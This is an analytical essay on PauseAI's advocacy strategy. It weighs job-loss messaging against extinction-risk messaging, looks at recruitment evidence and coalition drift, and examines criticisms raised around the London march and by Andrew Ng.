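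Job loss may not be the best familiar issue for introducing extinction risk. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Transformer gave no sample size or effect size, so this finding deserves less weight than the message test. Both findings can be true, because autonomous weapons may frighten people more than redundancy does without making them more likely to sign a petition. But if PauseAI wants people to see AI as dangerous, weapons may be a more direct way to do that than jobs, because a machine that chooses whom to kill is already close to the loss of control that PauseAI fears.

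Messages about children motivate people, and Trippenbach and colleagues think they appeal across party lines. But the worry is mostly about chatbots that befriend or harm children, and a company could fix much of that with age limits and better safeguards. So a campaigner would need longer to get from that worry to extinction than from the idea of a machine that can do any job.

### From concern to action

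People who prefer a message in a survey won't necessarily join a campaign, and job loss may be a poor subject for getting them to join. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the threat to it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about job loss could therefore lead people to retrain instead of protest. PauseAI's page may help with this because it presents automation as the deliberate goal of named companies, and people are more likely to protest against someone's plan than against a trend.

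Da Rui and Fournes cite research suggesting that conviction isn't enough to make people act either. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a high-risk American civil rights campaign. All of them believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. If PauseAI's recruits are similar, the ten local groups that the French chapter had launched since December may matter more than its op-ed.

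The commenter from CeSIA said that French people didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI, even though a CeSIA survey had found that they supported slowing or pausing AI. The commenter contrasted this with the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which had much wider support. Fournes answered that the institute had far more reach, having spent $17 million in 2024. He also conceded that some prominent scientists keep their distance from PauseAI's advocacy. If money and reputation are the obstacles, talking about jobs instead of extinction won't remove them.

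The risk of extinction has also drawn people to PauseAI since the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Ten months later, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI within days of alarming news about rogue AI agents and extinction. Many of them may never do anything else, so Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right about sustained mobilisation. But the sign-ups make the claim that most people shut out the subject look much weaker.

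### From jobs to extinction

The entry-point strategy depends most on people coming to share the fear of extinction, but this is the step with the least evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues questioned each respondent only once, so they couldn't observe anyone moving from concern about jobs to concern about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes don't report how many people recruited through jobs later came to worry about extinction. Their closest example is the London assembly, but people there probably didn't converge on a pause, and agreeing to one wouldn't have meant that they feared extinction.

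They do have a theory of how people change. Citing the sociologist Damon Centola, they argue that people take costly or controversial public positions after repeated contact with several others they trust, and that mass exposure alone isn't enough. On this theory, a worried teacher would come to fear extinction over months in a local group, while scrolling to the bottom of a web page would do little to persuade her. That is plausible, but it depends on who else is in the group. If half the members care much less about extinction, as in the Australian estimate, she might hear mostly about jobs and data centres.

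Volunteers who told their stories beneath the funding appeal mostly described a more direct route. One software developer learned about AGI from podcasts in 2025 and watched a talk from PauseAI's first conference the following January. The developer joined, went to the Brussels conference in February, and by March had quit work to volunteer full time. The developer mentioned that AI was replacing programmers only to explain why earning money to donate wasn't a better option. Readers of an AI safety forum are unusually likely to have started with concern about extinction, so their stories are weak evidence about the people PauseAI hopes to reach by talking about job loss.

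PauseAI could collect better evidence fairly easily. About two hundred people apply to volunteer across the federation every month, and PauseAI could ask each of them what worries them most and how they found it, then ask again six months later. It would also have to contact people who had dropped out, because otherwise the results might leave out recruits who never came to care about extinction.

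## Whether broad messaging weakens the case for a pause

Many people who object to PauseAI's broad messaging want a pause themselves. They fear that if the movement talks about jobs, deepfakes and corporate power, it will gain members but lose its focus on extinction, and that the new members will later settle for policies that don't prevent it.

### Extinction in speeches and lobbying

A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal, who was considering a donation, complained that a PauseAI representative's speech at the London march didn't mention extinction, and had noticed the same omission in campaigns aimed at British MPs. The commenter approved of marching with other groups and didn't mind that those groups' speakers had other concerns, but thought PauseAI was making a mistake if it was leaving out extinction as a tactic.

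Transformer reported that PauseAI's leadership team did speak of existential risk that day. Both accounts could be true, because at least two PauseAI leaders gave speeches. The parts of Irina Tavera's and Fournes's speeches that Transformer printed don't mention extinction. However, *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes going to the march because of extinction, disliking most of the speeches and liking Fournes's, so Fournes may well have mentioned extinction. PauseAI released photos and videos of the march but didn't print the speeches in its press release, and without a transcript it is hard to tell which speech the commenter meant.

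Another marcher made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, objecting to "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from speakers and organisers and calling it the worst possible basis for a popular front. So extinction was certainly part of the day, but people disagreed about whether it got too much attention or too little.

It was also prominent in what PauseAI sent to journalists. The press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 50%, and compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. (That range is higher than the typical answers in the surveys of AI researchers that PauseAI cites in its FAQ.)

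The complaint about MPs is more worrying, because some of PauseAI UK's requests to them make sense even to someone who isn't worried about extinction. It wants an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the UK AI Security Institute is told about attacks that use AI in new ways, and a law making developers liable for harm that people do with their systems. PauseAI UK supports such measures partly because they might reduce the danger and partly because winning them would increase its influence. But an MP could vote for both without learning that the people asking for them expect a catastrophe.

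A full-time PauseAI volunteer who commented on the blog post thought the march had lost little by being broad. The crowd was bigger than before, and the volunteer pointed out that the march was aimed at the public and the press, most of whom had barely thought about superintelligence. Da Rui and Fournes add that newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* have illustrated articles about public concern over AI with pictures of placards demanding a pause. They think readers come to see a pause as the natural demand for worried citizens to make.

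That is a good answer to the worry that the demand will get lost, but a weaker one if the worry is about extinction, since someone who sees a "Pause AI" placard above an article about jobs will probably assume the protesters were worried about jobs. A PauseAI speaker can easily fix this by mentioning extinction in one sentence, which wouldn't stop anyone else from talking about Apple's App Store. In the comments on the funding appeal, someone from PauseAI Australia had already asked a volunteer to raise the matter at the federation's international meetings.

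### Allies who don't have superintelligence in mind

When announcing the march on an online forum, a PauseAI UK organiser remarked that people in AI safety usually like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they see the actual partners. One reader replied that they and many others were worried about "conflationary alliances" backfiring.

The term "conflationary alliance" comes from Critch's *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". They described very different things, from introspection to knowing where one's limbs are, and most were surprised to hear the other answers. Yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable. Critch calls an alliance conflationary when it depends on this kind of confusion, with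 people uniting behind a word because each takes it to mean something they already care about. Members of such an alliance tend to resist attempts to define the word, because a clear definition would split them into factions.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to a series of posts on the idea, Critch adds that big-tent politics tends to produce these alliances but doesn't have to. Critch tries to avoid building one unless willing to say openly that people may mean different things by the word.

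PauseAI mostly met that standard in London. Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything, and the press release described each partner's aims separately. But some of the wording still left room for confusion. According to MLex, the coalition asked for AI to be "made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", and Critch suspects that "safety" is one of the words that hide disagreements. PauseAI mainly uses "safe" to mean that people won't lose control of the system, whereas a parent might mean that a chatbot won't encourage a child to self-harm. Some marchers also seem to have had a much shorter "pause" in mind than PauseAI does. PauseAI could find out how much its partners agree by asking them to sign a statement of what must happen before a pause can end.

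Another commenter on the announcement had a more fundamental objection. In this commenter's view, the main task is to get people to understand four things:

- AI models keep getting more capable.
- The companies really are trying to build something smarter than any human, partly by getting AI to improve itself.
- Nobody knows how to reliably control what such a system would want.
- Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

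People find this hard to keep in mind. Even employees of AI companies often slip back into imagining a much better chatbot, so the commenter thinks that talking about current harms unrelated to the control problem mostly distracts them. The commenter would feel differently if good, politically realistic policies already existed and only needed more votes. But the policies that would help are drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight of the chips used for AI, or negotiating a pause with China. The commenter thinks politicians will consider such policies only if they understand the danger fairly accurately.

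I​n a separate discussion, a PauseAI organiser argued that the public needs much less understanding than this. Most people can't explain the greenhouse effect in detail, and in the same way they don't need to know much about alignment beyond the idea that it is dangerous to create something smarter than yourself. The organiser also thought a pause was a big and stable enough target to survive some confusion, since it would help with most people's concerns. A critic replied that environmentalists had fairly simple science on their side and still did a lot of harm to their own cause by opposing nuclear power. (According to the blogger, one speaker at the London march complained that nuclear reactors would power new data centres.)

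The organiser is probably right about what it takes to get people to support a pause. But a government will also have to decide which systems the law covers, who gets exemptions and when the restrictions end. Supporters who don't know what the law is meant to prevent can't easily tell whether it has failed.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a limit on the largest language models would do little for people worried about AI art. The critic feared that a coalition with them would drift towards limits on image generators, which would do little about extinction, or towards rules that hurt small independent research groups while strengthening the biggest companies. Someone else asked in reply whether the people worried about extinction could win without allies. If the allies are influential enough to steer the coalition elsewhere, the people worried about extinction were probably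 too weak to succeed alone.

This reply works as long as the coalition's other victories are harmless. A law on image generators would take some of PauseAI's time but do it little other harm. The reply fails if a law entrenches the leading companies, or if a government passes one disappointing AI law and then treats the issue as settled.

Da Rui and Fournes also make their position harder to defend when they describe the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal". They would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared, and they hope to build a constituency that would back any serious safety policy. People who care about catastrophe might switch from supporting a pause to supporting, for example, international limits on particular dangerous abilities, but an illustrator who joined because a pause might protect her income has no reason to do so. A coalition that shares only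 the demand for a pause is therefore less flexible than the movement PauseAI wants to build.

One commenter thought the binding citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug requested would probably be a disaster, because much of the public has been so wrong about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another replied that an assembly pays a small number of delegates to study the issue in depth and hear from experts, and usually reaches sensible conclusions. If so, an assembly may be one of the better ways to give ordinary people the understanding that PauseAI's critics want them to have. But if a well-run assembly decided against a pause, PauseAI's partners would expect the government to carry out that decision.

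### Drift and capture

The PauseAI Australia director estimated that half of recruits care much less about extinction, though this is one person's impression of one chapter, not a survey result. The director also said there was a real danger of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle". To guard against this, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If someone brings up another subject, such as data centres, the volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

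This could work well in a politician's office, where the chapter can send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting. It is harder in volunteers' conversations with people they know, which is how da Rui and Fournes expect PauseAI to grow.

Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail, with a warning sign and a safeguard for each. One is that a pause might look like a plan for the West to stop while China continues, and another is that PauseAI might take money from better projects. The other three are more closely related to broad messaging.

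| What could go wrong | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| People see PauseAI as opposed to technology | Journalists call it Luddite, or supporters describe themselves as anti-technology | A positive demand, and a refusal to associate with general anti-AI sentiment |
| The movement drifts, or outsiders capture it | Chapters or their messages depart from PauseAI's core values | A charter, a revocable brand licence, a code of conduct, and approved training and messages |
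| Violent groups attach themselves to it | Any faction in or near the movement advocates or uses violence | Consistent nonviolence, and public rejection of anyone who advocates violence |

The charter binds chapters to a few founding documents, which they can add to but not contradict. If a chapter breaks the rules, PauseAI Global can take away its right to use the name. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass media requests to their national chapter, which sends important ones on to PauseAI's communications director. PauseAI also wants full control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, but had not finished arranging this when da Rui and Fournes wrote.

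These rules should stop a chapter from openly becoming a campaign against AI art. They are less useful against a gradual change of focus, because a chapter could accept every core position and still spend nearly all its time on data centres. If PauseAI then stopped the chapter from using its name, it would lose volunteers over a matter of emphasis. The licence also gives PauseAI no control over PauseAI US.

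The name is another safeguard because it contains the demand. PauseAI UK thinks this protects the group from the temptation to ask for less, and PauseAI's defenders say that a vaguer goal such as "environmental justice" is easier to distort. That seems right, but the name doesn't include the reason for a pause or how long it should last.

Another commenter passed on a different fear from a group chat, that if amateurs gather a lot of public anger at AI, more skilled political operators will take it over. AI companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and use it to block everyone else's work. The precedent was America's Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railways, but the railways may have ended up using it against their competitors.

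PauseAI replied that a precise demand makes tampering easier to notice, and that its nonpartisan approach and culture of critical thinking would also help. A director of PauseAI Australia gave the example of a volunteer who had suggested ethical investment guidelines that would consider how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. When the director took the idea to a meeting of chapters, someone with climate campaigning experience warned within minutes that companies could exploit it, much as they had with greenwashing.

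That is encouraging, but it involved a few experienced organisers. Members who joined because of their jobs might see nothing wrong with a treaty that let the leading companies continue "safety research" on more powerful systems. PauseAI's protection against capture therefore depends partly on members understanding the risk of extinction, though many of them joined for other reasons.

#### Marching with groups that criticise current AI

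PauseAI's refusal to associate with general anti-AI sentiment is consistent with the London march only if read fairly narrowly. Pull the Plug says it isn't anti-AI, and Real Media's *Pull the Plug* described the marchers as opposed to unregulated use of AI by governments and companies, not to AI itself. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched also wrote that the placards weren't against technology. But the blogger saw a placard that read "Fuck AI. Fuck it to death", and heard a man shouting against "clankers", an insulting word for robots. The event's name, March Against the Machines, also sounded anti-AI.

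The refusal looks less consistent when it comes to data centres. Da Rui and Fournes warn that PauseAI would lose credibility if people took it for a rebel group, at a time when parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. Yet Transformer reported that the march's organisers cited support from Global Action Plan, which coordinated several protests against data centres that weekend.

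PauseAI can reasonably say that it judges partners by what they stand for and how they behave, and that no organiser can be responsible for every placard. Its members also seem to have corrected one problem. After marchers chanted "Techbros, back in the basement!", members of PauseAI UK's group chat argued at length about the word "techbro", and one participant thought the word's opponents had won. But if it is a warning sign when supporters describe themselves as anti-technology, PauseAI should expect to see that sign more often when it marches with groups like these.

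PauseAI's protests would include some messages about other issues even if the group campaigned only on extinction, because protests attract people who already like protesting, and many of them have other causes. According to someone who attended a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024, the best speaker by far condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians.

PauseAI's supporters also argue that a public movement about AI will arise whatever PauseAI does. The commenter from CeSIA called this unavoidable and expected that without PauseAI some other group would lead it, perhaps over labour or copyright. Da Rui and Fournes add that unorganised anger could become hostile enough to discredit everyone who worries about AI safety. The American walkout in October, which went ahead without PauseAI on its list of partners, suggests the supporters are right that other movements will appear.

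This is a strong reason for people who fear extinction to organise, but it doesn't show that they should organise broadly. If other groups will campaign on jobs and copyright anyway, PauseAI might be more useful as the group that always talks about extinction. The CeSIA commenter defended PauseAI on the grounds that it focuses on catastrophic risks.

### Choosing a message because it works

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks campaigners choose whichever fears persuade the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find out what will turn people against AI. He cites a large study which found that warnings about extinction had largely failed, warnings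 about warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act.

Ng doesn't mention PauseAI. He attributes the study only to "a UK group" and credits the blog AI Panic for pointing it out. Transformer had reported a similar finding about autonomous weapons from Social Change Lab, which may be the group he means. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* describes another project, which would test messages about several harms because of a "mobilization gap" in which most people are worried about AI but few do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues were also interested in getting people to act.

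Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can mention the cost of cigarettes first, if the patient will listen to that, as long as the doctor is honest about the cost and doesn't hide the risk of cancer. A speaker who left out extinction to avoid putting people off would break PauseAI's rule against tactical self-censorship, but the rule doesn't clearly forbid exaggerating the other harms.

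Ng thinks some companies that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it had little to do with, and that the public greatly overestimates the environmental harm of data centres. PauseAI France collected more than seventy testimonies for the jobs campaign. If some of the people who gave them blamed AI for something that a bad budget caused, a hostile journalist could use that to cast doubt on everything else PauseAI says, including about extinction. Sticking to the facts, as the Australian chapter does on data centres, would be a good rule for the whole federation.

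Ng also asks whether campaigners hold a consistent position or just promote whatever might sway the public. PauseAI does fairly well on this test. Its campaigns have focused at different times on summits, jobs and the international race, but it has asked for a pause since 2023, and PauseAI UK considers job automation and autonomous weapons important in their own right.

His criticism applies more strongly to how PauseAI describes the jobs campaign to funders. A worker who read in the funding appeal that her worries were an entry point to another subject might feel used, even though the campaign page mentions extinction. The PauseAI organiser who defended broad coalitions had suggested a more candid approach, in which PauseAI's leaders would say they care mostly about extinction but would like to join forces with artists who have lost work to AI. The organiser thought most people would be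 fine with that.
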